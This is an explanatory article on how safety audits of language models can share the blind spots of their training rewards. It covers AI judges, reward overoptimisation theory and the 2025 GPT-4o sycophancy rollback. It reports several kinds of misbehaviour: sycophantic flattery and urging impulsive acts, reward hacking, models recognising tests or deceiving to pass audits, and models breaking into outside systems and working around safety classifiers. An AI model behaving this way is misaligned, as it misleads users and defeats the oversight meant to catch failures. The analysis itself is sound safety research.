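# Safety audits that share the blind spots of the training objective

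## What training rewards and what a safety audit measures

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly by reward. Software scores the models' answers, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more common. Developers also check the models for harmful or degraded behaviour, before release and while people use them. An audit is any such check, by a person or a program.

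An audit can detect a given failure only if its results change when the failure happens. If the audit and the reward draw on the same ratings, grading model or kind of test question, a flaw that raises the reward can leave the audit's result unchanged, or even improve it, while the model gets worse in some way that neither of them measures.

### One model update, from first examples to release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updated the models in ChatGPT at the time, and most of the steps are common practice. The process starts with a base model, which has learned to continue text by training on a very large body of writing. In supervised fine-tuning, people or existing models write ideal responses to a broad set of prompts, and the developer trains the base model to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model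 answers a prompt, one or more reward signals score the answer, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

People cannot read millions of answers, so the developer asks them to compare pairs of answers and trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer a number r and is fitted so that a larger gap r(A) − r(B) means a higher probability that a person would pick A. Other ratings come from automatic graders, such as a program that runs the code the model wrote, or a language model with a marking scheme (an AI judge). *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) describes the standard recipe as fine-tuning, then a reward model, then optimisation with a restraint. The restraint is usually a penalty for drifting far from where the model started. Some methods learn from the chosen and rejected answers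 without a separate reward model, and others let a model generate the preferences from principles that people wrote.

A developer normally mixes several signals. In the simplest arrangement the training objective is a weighted sum,

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₖrₖ,

where each r is one signal and each w its weight. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the answer, and agreement with its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. Every one of these signals is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something the developer wants. A thumbs-up stands in for usefulness, and a passed software test stands in for working code. Candour, say, may have no term in the sum at all, and then training protects it only so far as some other term happens to move with it.

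Training produces a candidate model, which at OpenAI often combines many small adjustments that staff tested separately. The candidate then goes through a series of checks. The first are test suites, which are fixed collections of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. OpenAI ran them on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and called the results a proxy for usefulness. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length. Safety evaluations could block a release, but in early 2025 they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and OpenAI measured hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. When it described this process, OpenAI promised to treat both as reasons to block a release. Finally, the company gave the candidate to a small share of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and people decided whether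 to launch.

Two other tools are classifiers and monitors. A classifier sorts text into categories, such as harmful and harmless, and can either score a test or block a live answer. A monitor reads what a model does, live or from logs, and flags what looks wrong. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes monitoring Claude Mythos Preview both during training and in use inside the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two later models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, reports that internal monitoring detected Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it covered. Outside testers also examined versions of the model, and their findings informed the launch decision.

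### Four ways an audit inherits from the objective

Agreement among this many checks may not be strong evidence, as Ulurmak and Kurban explain. A high proxy score alone can't show that the proxy has diverged from its target, the thing it stands in for. Detecting that takes a second measurement, of the target itself. If the second measurement reuses the proxy's test items, judge, reward model or selection rule, errors common to both can make them agree when they shouldn't.

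Ulurmak and Kurban's survey draws on 373 studies from 2018 to 2026, grouped into eight streams, including benchmark validity, AI judges, reward hacking (raising the score without doing the intended work) and governance. The studies differ too much for a pooled estimate, and Ulurmak and Kurban call their framework an organising hypothesis. They also name results that would count against it. If stronger optimisation raises both the learned reward and an independent measure of the target, across repeated runs and changed conditions, over-optimisation is the wrong diagnosis for that case. If the two measures disagree, that doesn't prove over-optimisation, because the independent measure may be noisy.

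An invented product will do for all four routes: a developer is updating a model that tutors school pupils.

A safety audit can share a blind spot with training when both use the same signal. For example, an AI tutor may be trained to earn high ratings from pupils, and the release experiment may compare pupils' ratings of the old and new tutors. If the new tutor hands over finished answers, pupils learn less but enjoy the sessions more, so its reward rises and the results favour release. Adding more pupils to the experiment doesn't reveal the problem, because a larger sample only measures the ratings more precisely. OpenAI used user feedback in both the reward and the release test for a GPT-4o update, which it withdrew in April 2025 for sycophancy, because the model tended to flatter and agree with users.

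Suppose an AI judge scores the tutor's explanations during training and gives too much credit to long, assured ones. The tutor's explanations become longer and more assured. If the developer then uses the same judge, or a related one that shares its bias, to compare the old tutor with the new one, that bias will inflate the measured improvement.

Some real projects use the same judge for training and evaluation. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) used the same version of GPT-4o and the same grading template to compute the reward for factual questions and to mark the SimpleQA benchmark, although it used a different judge for a second benchmark. According to the same paper, a weak judge may mark very long wrong answers as correct. *Autorubric* (2026) used one Gemini model as the judge in both training and evaluation, and training appeared to raise the score by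 0.039. With a judge from another company, the gain was 0.023 and no longer distinguishable from zero. This comparison doesn't show how much the shared judge mattered, because the second judge marked newly generated answers, and the whole difference between the two gains came from a higher score for the untrained model.

A model related to the training judge may be a poor substitute for an independent judge. *Preference Leakage* (2025) studied a similar setup, in which one model writes training data, a student model learns from it, and a judge scores the student. The paper measured how much the judge's scores favoured that student. This bias averaged 23.6% when the judge had written the data itself, 19.3% when the data-writing model was descended from the judge, 8.9% when the two were different models from the same family, and 2.8% when they came from different families. The judge and student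 were linked through training data rather than reward, so the percentages don't carry over, but the ordering is what one would expect if related models share preferences.

Preferences shared by the training judge and the evaluator can also hide damage that an unbiased measure detects. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted known biases in a training judge, including one towards particular wording and one towards answers that praise themselves. With both of these, the biased reward kept rising after a certain point while an unbiased reward fell or stalled. Yet some of the affected models lost very little on general tests such as Arena-Hard, where a language model picks the better of two answers. The paper suggests that the habits the models had learned happened to suit that evaluator.

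A developer can instead keep one judge out of training. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used its large judge model only for evaluation. It measured how often this judge labelled the trained model's answer as hacking in cases where the training reward had scored that answer above the earlier model's. A high rate suggests that the reward itself is at fault. However, a judge kept out of training can err on the same answers as the one used in training, since separate AI models often make the same mistakes.

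**Similar test cases.** The tutor's developer trains it on tidy, single-question algebra exercises and writes the test suite from the same template with new numbers. The tutor passes, but when real pupils bring half-remembered problems and a wrong first step, it builds on that step without pointing out the mistake. The tests missed this failure because they included no such problems. The signal and the judge were not at fault, since a careful human marker would have given the test answers the same high score. Anthropic says it built no clones or near-clones of its alignment evaluations for use in training Claude Mythos Preview, which guards against one form of this problem.

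A safety audit can share the reward's blind spots when both come from the same written specification or the same team. The tutor's guidelines call for encouragement but don't mention pupils who are about to sit an exam they will fail. The people who design the reward and the people who write the tests both work from these guidelines, and neither group thinks to check whether the tutor will give bad news. They could use different data and different judges and still leave the same gap.

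This is the hardest of the four to avoid, because an auditor needs some account of what the developer wants. At OpenAI, the Model Spec informed the reward signals, and the staff who tried out each candidate model had, in the company's words, "internalized" the spec. Anthropic trains Claude towards a written constitution, and its risk assessment counts actions that violate that constitution as harmful. It also counts actions that are self-evidently undesirable on other grounds, so it can cover failures that the constitution's drafters did not foresee. How much that helps depends on who the assessors are and whether they think of such failures.

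### What makes a failure invisible

*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) gives a definition that fits all these cases. A system is in a blind spot when it is failing but every measurement in use stays within its normal range, meaning the range of readings that measurement gives when the system works. If s is the state of the system and M is the set of measurements in use, then δ(s, M) = 1 when at least one reading falls outside its normal range and 0 otherwise. A blind spot is a failure for which δ(s, M) = 0.

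Even a good test suite can therefore detect one kind of failure and miss another. Bajaj cites a deployed system whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while the diversity of its output fell by a factor of 6.5. The accuracy figures were correct, but anyone who relied on them alone would have concluded that nothing had changed.

Bajaj then distinguishes two kinds of blindness, using M* for every measurement that someone could make from the signals the system gives off. Blindness is incidental when δ(s, M) = 0 but δ(s, M*) = 1, meaning that a usable check exists and nobody ran it. It is structural when δ(s, M*) = 0, meaning that no analysis of the available signals could reveal the failure. If the tutor's logs show it handing over answers and no one counts how often, the blindness is incidental, and the developer could fix it in an afternoon. If the worry is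 whether pupils can solve the problem a month later, and the logs stop at the end of the session, the blindness is structural, and the developer needs other evidence, such as an exam.

Anthropic wrote in its September 2026 assessment of incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests that its pre-release auditing had not warned of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests aimed at the behaviour, including a hacking exercise with a faulty set-up and no permitted solution. The gap in the auditing looks incidental, because someone could presumably have written that exercise earlier, though it is much easier to think of afterwards.

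The boundary between the two kinds is less firm than the symbols suggest. Bajaj's example of structural blindness is a bug in TRL, a widely used open-source library for reinforcement learning. The code used an average over a whole response where the calculation needed a separate ratio for each token (a word or piece of a word). Training curves looked healthy, and a contributor found the error only by comparing the code with a published specification. But Bajaj also lists an audit of the per-token ratios as a way to detect the bug. A developer can compute those ratios during training, so the blindness would be incidental if they count as available.

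Bajaj is an independent researcher, and the paper's citations are not always sound. Its reference for Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target, leads to a paper on software maintenance. The paper's definitions don't depend on its citations, but its count of silent failures, 19 of 36 public incidents, needs more caution because Bajaj chose and labelled the incidents, and most didn't involve a training reward.

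### Deception, test recognition and leaked questions

A bad model can also get good audit results through other failures, such as deliberate deception, where a model with its own aims produces harmless-looking behaviour in order to pass. A shared blind spot doesn't require such aims. A tutoring model that hands over answers, for example, does so openly, and anyone who looked would see it.

A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it does with real users, so the audit measures unrepresentative behaviour. This differs from a shared blind spot, where the audit can miss a problem even when the model behaves identically in both settings.

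Leaked test questions are a third problem, because a model can score well by recall if the questions or their answers get into its training data. This still happens at leading developers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's risk assessment flagged that some evaluations had leaked into training data, and that Anthropic called the criticism fair. Leakage fits Bajaj's definition of blindness, and Bajaj includes it, but it needs a different remedy. Fresh, secret questions prevent a model from scoring well by recall, but they don't correct a judge that scores long answers too highly, because it will do the same on the new questions.

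## How optimisation harms the qualities nobody measures

An audit's blind spot does harm only if a quality the audit doesn't check gets worse. Training on a reward makes that more likely, because improving what the reward measures often uses up something that other qualities need, such as space in an answer or a pupil's patience. Economists studied the same problem in employees long before developers trained chatbots this way.

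### Paying for the part of a job that shows

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents, who preferred a fixed wage, expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills in favour of the basic skills the tests covered.

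In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort t = (t₁, …, tₙ) among several tasks, and the employer sees only noisy signals of it, x = μ(t) + ε. Pay is αᵀx + β, where α sets the rate for each signal and β is fixed. The worker chooses the t that maximises αᵀμ(t) minus the personal cost of the effort. The employer's benefit may depend on tasks that affect no signal at all. If the worker's cost depends only on total effort, a higher rate for one task draws effort away from the others. They show that a fixed wage can then be the best contract, even when some of the output is easy to measure. The case for rewarding a measurable task weakens as the competing tasks become harder to measure. They also suggest splitting the job, with one worker doing the easily measured tasks for strong incentive pay and another doing the rest.

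*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) models an AI system that divides a fixed amount of effort among N qualities, of which the evaluation covers K. The developer values quality i at wᵢ, and the reward weights it at rᵢ. A number λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the reward drives behaviour in place of the developer's real aims, so the system behaves as though its weight for quality i were λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ. For a quality outside the evaluation, rᵢ is zero and only (1 − λ)wᵢ remains. Dividing the system's weight for each quality by wᵢ gives a distortion index, which is lowest for the qualities outside the evaluation. With diminishing returns to effort, those qualities never get more effort than the developer would want, and usually get less.

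When total effort is fixed, a quality with an index above 1 can still lose effort to another quality, so Wang and Huang aren't quite right to treat such an index as a sign that the quality will get too much. For example, with λ = ½, three equally valued qualities with reward weights of 10, 1.2 and 0 have indices of 5.5, 1.1 and 0.5, and the second can lose effort to the first. The index is more useful for comparing qualities than for judging one alone, and a developer can compute it only for qualities that somebody has thought to list.

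The number of ways an agent's work can be good or bad may also grow quickly as the agent gets more tools. If many pairs of tools interact, and each of those pairs adds at least one new quality, the number of qualities grows at least with the square of the number of tools. Unless evaluation grows as fast, the share of qualities it covers shrinks toward zero. This share counts trivial and vital qualities equally, so its decline doesn't show how much harm results.

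### What happens to an omitted quality

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask how bad the result of optimisation can get when some qualities go unmeasured. They describe the world by L numbers, s₁ to s_L, one for each quality that people care about. Utility U(s) rises with each quality. Resources are limited, so only states with c(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where the function c also rises with each quality. Each quality has a lowest possible value, bᵢ.

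A person then gives an optimiser a proxy that depends on only J of the L qualities and rises with each of those. The optimiser changes the world step by step, by any route within the resource limit, until the proxy is as high as it can go.

Theorem 1 states that if this process settles at some state s\*, every omitted quality is at its floor there. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that an omitted quality k is still above its floor at s\*.
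2. Lower k by a small amount ε. The proxy stays the same, because it doesn't depend on k.
3. The cost falls, because it rises and falls with every quality, and this leaves some of the resource unused.
4. Spend it on raising an included quality j by a small amount δ. The new state is possible and has a higher proxy value than s\*.
5. So s\* didn't maximise the proxy, and the optimiser would not have settled there.

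The result holds even with perfect measurements of the included qualities. It doesn't yet prove harm, though, because, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note, a state with the omitted qualities at their lowest values may not be a bad one.

By Theorem 2, the harm has no limit when, for every level of utility, the set of states within the resource budget and at least that good is compact, ignoring the floors. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any one direction must lead to states that either exceed the budget or are worse than that level, so huge gains in one quality can't keep making up for huge losses in another. When this condition holds, fully optimising any incomplete proxy brings utility down to any chosen level, however low, or below it, provided the floor under an omitted quality is low enough. If the condition fails, utility doesn't stay down for at least one incomplete proxy and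 one route to its maximum. The usual reason for the condition to hold is diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of a quality adds less utility for the resources it takes.

### A recommender system in numbers

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. It has four qualities: advertising revenue (A), quality of engagement (B), diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Utility is A + B + C + D. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so A² + B² + C² + D² can't exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers build their proxy from A and B.

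The paper describes the starting point only as high in diversity and well-being. The following figures are illustrative assumptions, not the paper's. The system starts at A = B = 1 and C = D = 7, no quality can fall below zero, and the proxy is A + B. A and B rise together while C and D fall together, and the system always uses the whole budget.

| Stage | A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy (A + B) | Utility |
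|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Early gains | 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Gains used up | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

An audit of A and B shows improvement throughout optimisation. This is accurate until utility peaks, because users do become better off. After that, the audit results keep improving while utility declines. Utility falls by almost 2 points during the last 1% of growth in the proxy.

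An audit of C has the opposite fault, because it shows a decline from the first step, even while utility climbs from 16 to 20. A fall in one quality therefore does not by itself prove harm. To interpret it, an auditor needs some idea of what the system gained in exchange and what that gain is worth.

The floors at zero keep the example within the assumptions of Theorem 1, because a sum of squares increases with each quality only above zero. They also limit the damage, whereas the unlimited loss in Theorem 2 requires qualities that can keep getting worse.

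### When leaving something out is harmless

A floor can even turn the result into a gain. If the same system started at A = B = 1 and C = D = 5, with nearly half its budget unused, utility would rise from 12 to 14.1. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth objects that Theorem 2 only describes what would happen if the floors were low enough, and they might not be. Neth also finds the theorem's condition too strict because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit, and a proxy can clearly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

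Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance, which requires that some omitted quality is above its floor today and that every possible state with that quality at its floor is worse than today. Together with Theorem 1, this guarantees that full optimisation leaves people worse off than they started. But full optimisation can leave people worse off even when the condition fails. In the table's example, a state with no diversity and 5.8 of everything else has a utility of 17.3, above the starting 16, so Actual Balance doesn't hold for diversity (or, by symmetry, for well-being). Optimising the proxy still does harm because it removes both at once.

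The proof of Theorem 1 depends on step 3, where lowering the omitted quality frees something that the proxy can use. Some qualities don't compete with the proxy in this way. For example, how well a tutoring model explains fractions probably has little to do with whether it keeps pupils' personal details private. We then have no particular reason to expect training on explanations to damage privacy, although it doesn't protect privacy either.

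Some qualities improve together. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) gives the standard definitions, under which two tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes further effort on the other harder, and complements if it makes it easier. A tutor that gets better at algebra probably also gets better at noticing a pupil's wrong first step, even if the reward covers only the algebra. Holmstrom and Milgrom's main results come from a version of their model in which all tasks draw on one pool of attention, which rules out such cases.

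Omitting a quality from the proxy can also be harmless if the proxy already includes the quality that adds more utility per unit of budget. In one of Neth's examples, utility is x + 2y, the budget is x + y ≤ 5, and the proxy is y alone. Each unit of y uses as much of the budget as a unit of x but adds twice as much utility, so maximising the proxy also maximises utility.

Finally, the optimiser may stop early. In the table, stopping anywhere before the proxy reaches 14 leaves users better off than at the start. The theorems describe where optimisation ends up but not how soon the turning point comes, which for language models has to be found by experiment.

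### The turning point in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton made the best-known measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its score the gold reward. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. Then they optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the gold reward.

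They used reinforcement learning and a simpler method, best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. To say how far either method had moved the model, they used the KL divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of its answers differ from those at the start. For best-of-n this is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward followed

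R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The larger β is, the sooner optimising the proxy stops raising gold reward. Under the first formula, gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under the second, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The proxy score kept rising past the peak, so anyone who saw only that score would have seen steady progress. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

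Larger proxies had a smaller β, and more preference data helped once there were about 2,000 comparisons. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. The penalty usually used to limit drift from the starting model had the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early, though according to the paper this result may depend on the training settings.

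These curves resemble the recommender's, but they don't directly test the omitted-quality theorems, because the proxies learned an imperfect copy of the gold reward, not one with a quality removed. Gao and colleagues think the decline came mainly from answers unlike those the proxies had learned from. In their example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length after it has stopped helping. The gold reward is also only another model's score, so if it shares errors with the proxies, real quality could be falling while both scores rise.

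Testing a reward model on more data like its training data may not reveal its weaknesses. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* describes a reward model that correctly penalises harmful answers in ordinary styles. Its training data contains almost no harmful answers in which a cat emoji replaces every space, and it mistakenly scores these highly. Its average error stays tiny because such answers are rare, but a model optimised against it may learn to produce them. This worst-case analysis shows that low average error doesn't rule out this failure, but not how often it happens.

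*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves in methods that learn from chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the square root of that divergence, fitted about as well as the formula, so the general shape is better established than the exact formula.

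*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that for a family of selection methods that includes best-of-n, true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger. Someone who can measure true reward, and has seen it rise and then fall, can stop there without missing a later peak. But true reward can also fall first and then rise, in which case stopping at the first fall would be a mistake.

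How far to optimise also depends on how much the reward model has learned. In the theory of Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K can raise true reward by no more than roughly

σ√(2 min{K, log(pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true reward among answers and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K passes log(pM), moving further from the starting model can't raise this limit, and it risks exploiting the proxy's errors. More data raises the limit only slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by about 40%.

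Aouad and colleagues tested how the peak gain depends on the amount of data, M, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The peak gain closely followed the square root of log M, which fitted far better than M or the square root of M. For the smallest proxy, log M itself fitted about equally well. The labels again came from a model, and the paper leaves tests with human preferences to future work.

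### Changing the proxy along the way

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest that people keep using proxies but update them as the world changes. At regular intervals, a person checks the current state of the world and either keeps the proxy, replaces it or switches the optimiser off.

To choose the new proxy, the person needs each quality's sensitivity, (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂c/∂sᵢ), which is the utility gained per unit of resource used on it. In the recommender example, this is 1/(2sᵢ). At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers were right to begin with those two. At the best point all four sensitivities equal 0.1, so moving resources between qualities cannot raise utility. Beyond that point, a unit of resource adds more utility if it goes to diversity or well-being.

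Theorem 3 generalises this. If the proxy can include only J qualities, contains the J most sensitive ones, and holds the others fixed at their current values, then any small enough change that raises the proxy also raises utility. The person chooses the qualities again before the world has changed too much. The guarantee lasts until the J + 1 most sensitive qualities are equally sensitive.

The theorem assumes that the optimiser is efficient, meaning that it lowers an omitted quality only to gain something for the proxy. Without that assumption, the optimiser might wreck an omitted quality for a negligible gain, and the safest policy in the worst case would be to switch it off immediately. The theorem also assumes that the person can react faster than the world changes and that the optimiser does not interfere with the off switch.

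Knowing the sensitivities is the hardest requirement. The designers left out well-being because they couldn't measure it well, but the remedy requires them to know how much a little more of it would be worth. Neth makes this objection and adds that anyone who could measure every quality would have little need for a proxy. A stronger version of the remedy does reach the best possible state, but it requires putting the most and least sensitive qualities in the proxy and holding all the others constant, which is also difficult if nobody is measuring them.

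Neth suggests a more modest rule: optimise the best available proxy, and stop when things start getting worse overall. This requires knowing only whether true utility is rising or falling, though even that can be hard to tell, because harm may appear late or come from something other than the optimiser. An audit could show the direction if it covered the right qualities. In the recommender example, an audit of A and B would never signal a stop, while an audit of C would signal one at the first step and forgo the whole gain from 16 to 20.

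Developers already do something similar when they collect new human judgements during training and fit a new reward model to them. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by dividing a total distance d into k equal rounds, each with a new reward model. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, gold reward after the last round is

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k),

an improvement of βd log k over a single round. Going from one round to two is therefore worth as much as going from two to four. The new judgements correct errors that the reward model made about the raters' preferences. If the raters themselves can't tell whether an answer is candid, asking them again won't add candour to the reward.

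### When the proxy includes everything

A complete list of qualities doesn't remove the problem, because the proxy can still trade them off at the wrong rates. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) studies proxies that rise with every quality people care about. Fully optimising such a proxy leads to the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no quality can improve unless another gets worse. Depending on the proxy, the result can be any point on the frontier, including the one people like least. By Theorem 6.1, if the set of possible states is bounded, a proxy of this kind can hold utility at or below a level η exactly when some point on the frontier has utility η or less.

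Their example is an AI system that runs a restaurant and whose goals are to serve many meals and to satisfy customers. It has accurate figures for both. Depending on the weights its proxy gives the two, it may end up serving as many meals as possible while leaving customers with no satisfaction at all.

In the recommender example, suppose the designers include all four qualities but give revenue ten times the weight of each of the others. Maximising 10A + B + C + D gives A = 9.85 and about 0.99 for each of the rest. Utility is 12.8, lower than the 14.1 from leaving out diversity and well-being altogether. An audit that reported the four qualities separately would show three of them close to zero, while one that combined them using the reward's own weights would show a large improvement.

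Cross and colleagues also consider a developer who compares the system's values with people's on sampled states, and accepts the system if they nearly always agree to within a small tolerance. In a continuous world, some disastrous set of values always passes this test, such as human values with a very narrow spike added at the worst possible state. Random sampling will almost certainly miss the spike, but a strong enough optimiser will find it.

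Such a spike would be an unnatural result of training, and the theorems prove only that harmful proxies exist. Working out how likely they are requires further assumptions about how proxies arise and which outcomes are available. According to Aouad and colleagues' summary, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) derives a high probability of catastrophe in a model where an agent optimises over a very large set of outcomes. Cross and colleagues favour limiting the optimisation itself. One design they mention is the quantiliser, which picks from the top fraction q of actions instead of always taking the best one. A larger q makes it less likely to pick the spike, but also loses more of what the proxy gets right.

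## Release tests and graders that read the same signal as the reward

Gao and colleagues' curves came from an experiment that used one model's scores in place of real quality. Developers have since seen similar patterns in their products and their own evaluations. The best-documented case is the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was one of the models behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were then using each week. The update combined several changes that OpenAI hoped would make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT keeps from a person's earlier conversations) and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people sometimes rate agreeable answers more highly, and OpenAI believes the changes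 together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A signal can lose influence in this way without changing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal has a weight of 1 and feedback a weight of w, the candid answer earns 0.8 + 0.5w and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.9w. Training favours candour when w is below 0.5 and flattery when it is above. If w starts at 0, a change that adds 0.3 leaves training in favour of candour, but two such changes make it favour flattery. OpenAI similarly said that each of its changes had looked beneficial individually, but that the combination may have tipped the balance.

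In this example, an A/B test that counts only user feedback favours the flattering model whatever the value of w, so the developer can't use the result to determine which side of the line the reward is on. OpenAI's A/B test had much the same weakness because it also counted thumbs ratings. The small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it.

The offline tests, which OpenAI ran before any user saw the model, also looked good, but for a different reason. They included no measure of sycophancy, even though the Model Spec explicitly discourages it and staff had discussed the risk for some time. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that these tests used thumbs ratings. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but hadn't yet made their work part of the release process. A sycophancy test would fill this gap, but the A/B test would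 still count approval given within minutes of an answer.

Some expert testers who talked to the model before launch reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. Sycophancy was not on their list of things to look for, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' vague warning and good metrics. It launched because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

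The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday they could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began fully restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

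User feedback helped to reveal a problem that it had also helped to cause. OpenAI doesn't explain which signals were decisive. One plausible reason feedback had both effects is that users can explain in a written complaint what is wrong with an answer, while an average of thumbs ratings doesn't include that information.

OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account, it said it would also change its release process by testing for sycophancy before launch and formally approving each model's behaviour. It would block a launch on qualitative evidence even when the A/B results were good, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some models early.

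OpenAI called its explanation of the causes an early assessment. It published no reward weights and no results from training without the thumbs signal, so readers can't tell from the incident how much of the sycophancy came from that signal. Memory may also have contributed, since OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases.

### Models trained to sound warm

A controlled experiment can separate such causes. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, changed only the tone of the answers that models learned from. They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 answers in a warmer style while keeping their meaning and factual content. They then trained five models (Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o itself) to imitate the rewritten answers. This supervised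 fine-tuning used no reward, but like training on a reward, it pushed the models towards one quality and included nothing to protect the others.

The models became warmer, according to both an automatic measure and human raters, but they also made more mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues tested them on general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medical questions (MedQA) and conspiracy theories (Disinfo). The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, depending on the task. Warmth training raised error rates by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA.

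The gap generally widened when the user expressed feelings or a mistaken belief:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Any of three emotions (happiness, sadness or anger) | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong answer that the user believed | 11 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

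The paper's abstract gives a rise of 10 to 30 points, which is well above the average for plain questions.

Warmth itself seems to be the main cause. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, error rates ended up between 3 points higher and 13 points lower than the originals'. Warm answers were shorter on average, but a gap of 7 points remained after adjusting for length. Instructing three of the models to be warm, without training them, had a weaker and less consistent effect. GPT-4o both rewrote the training answers and marked the tests. Any bias towards writing like its own should have helped the warm models, and the researchers also checked its marks against human ones.

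A developer could easily have missed the damage. The warm models did about as well as the originals on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, and on MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the warm models refused about as often as before. None of these benchmarks tests how a model responds when a user is sad or confidently wrong.

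Yet three of the four tests that revealed the damage, TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, are also widely used, and errors rose on all three even when the question was asked on its own. Whether "standard tests" would have missed the problem therefore depends on which ones the developer ran. It is harder to say how much the problem matters in practice. Companies may train their models in more elaborate ways, and people may rarely share something personal while asking a factual question. But the training conversations were fairly ordinary, and a companion app might train on much more emotional ones.

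### Wrong answers that people approve

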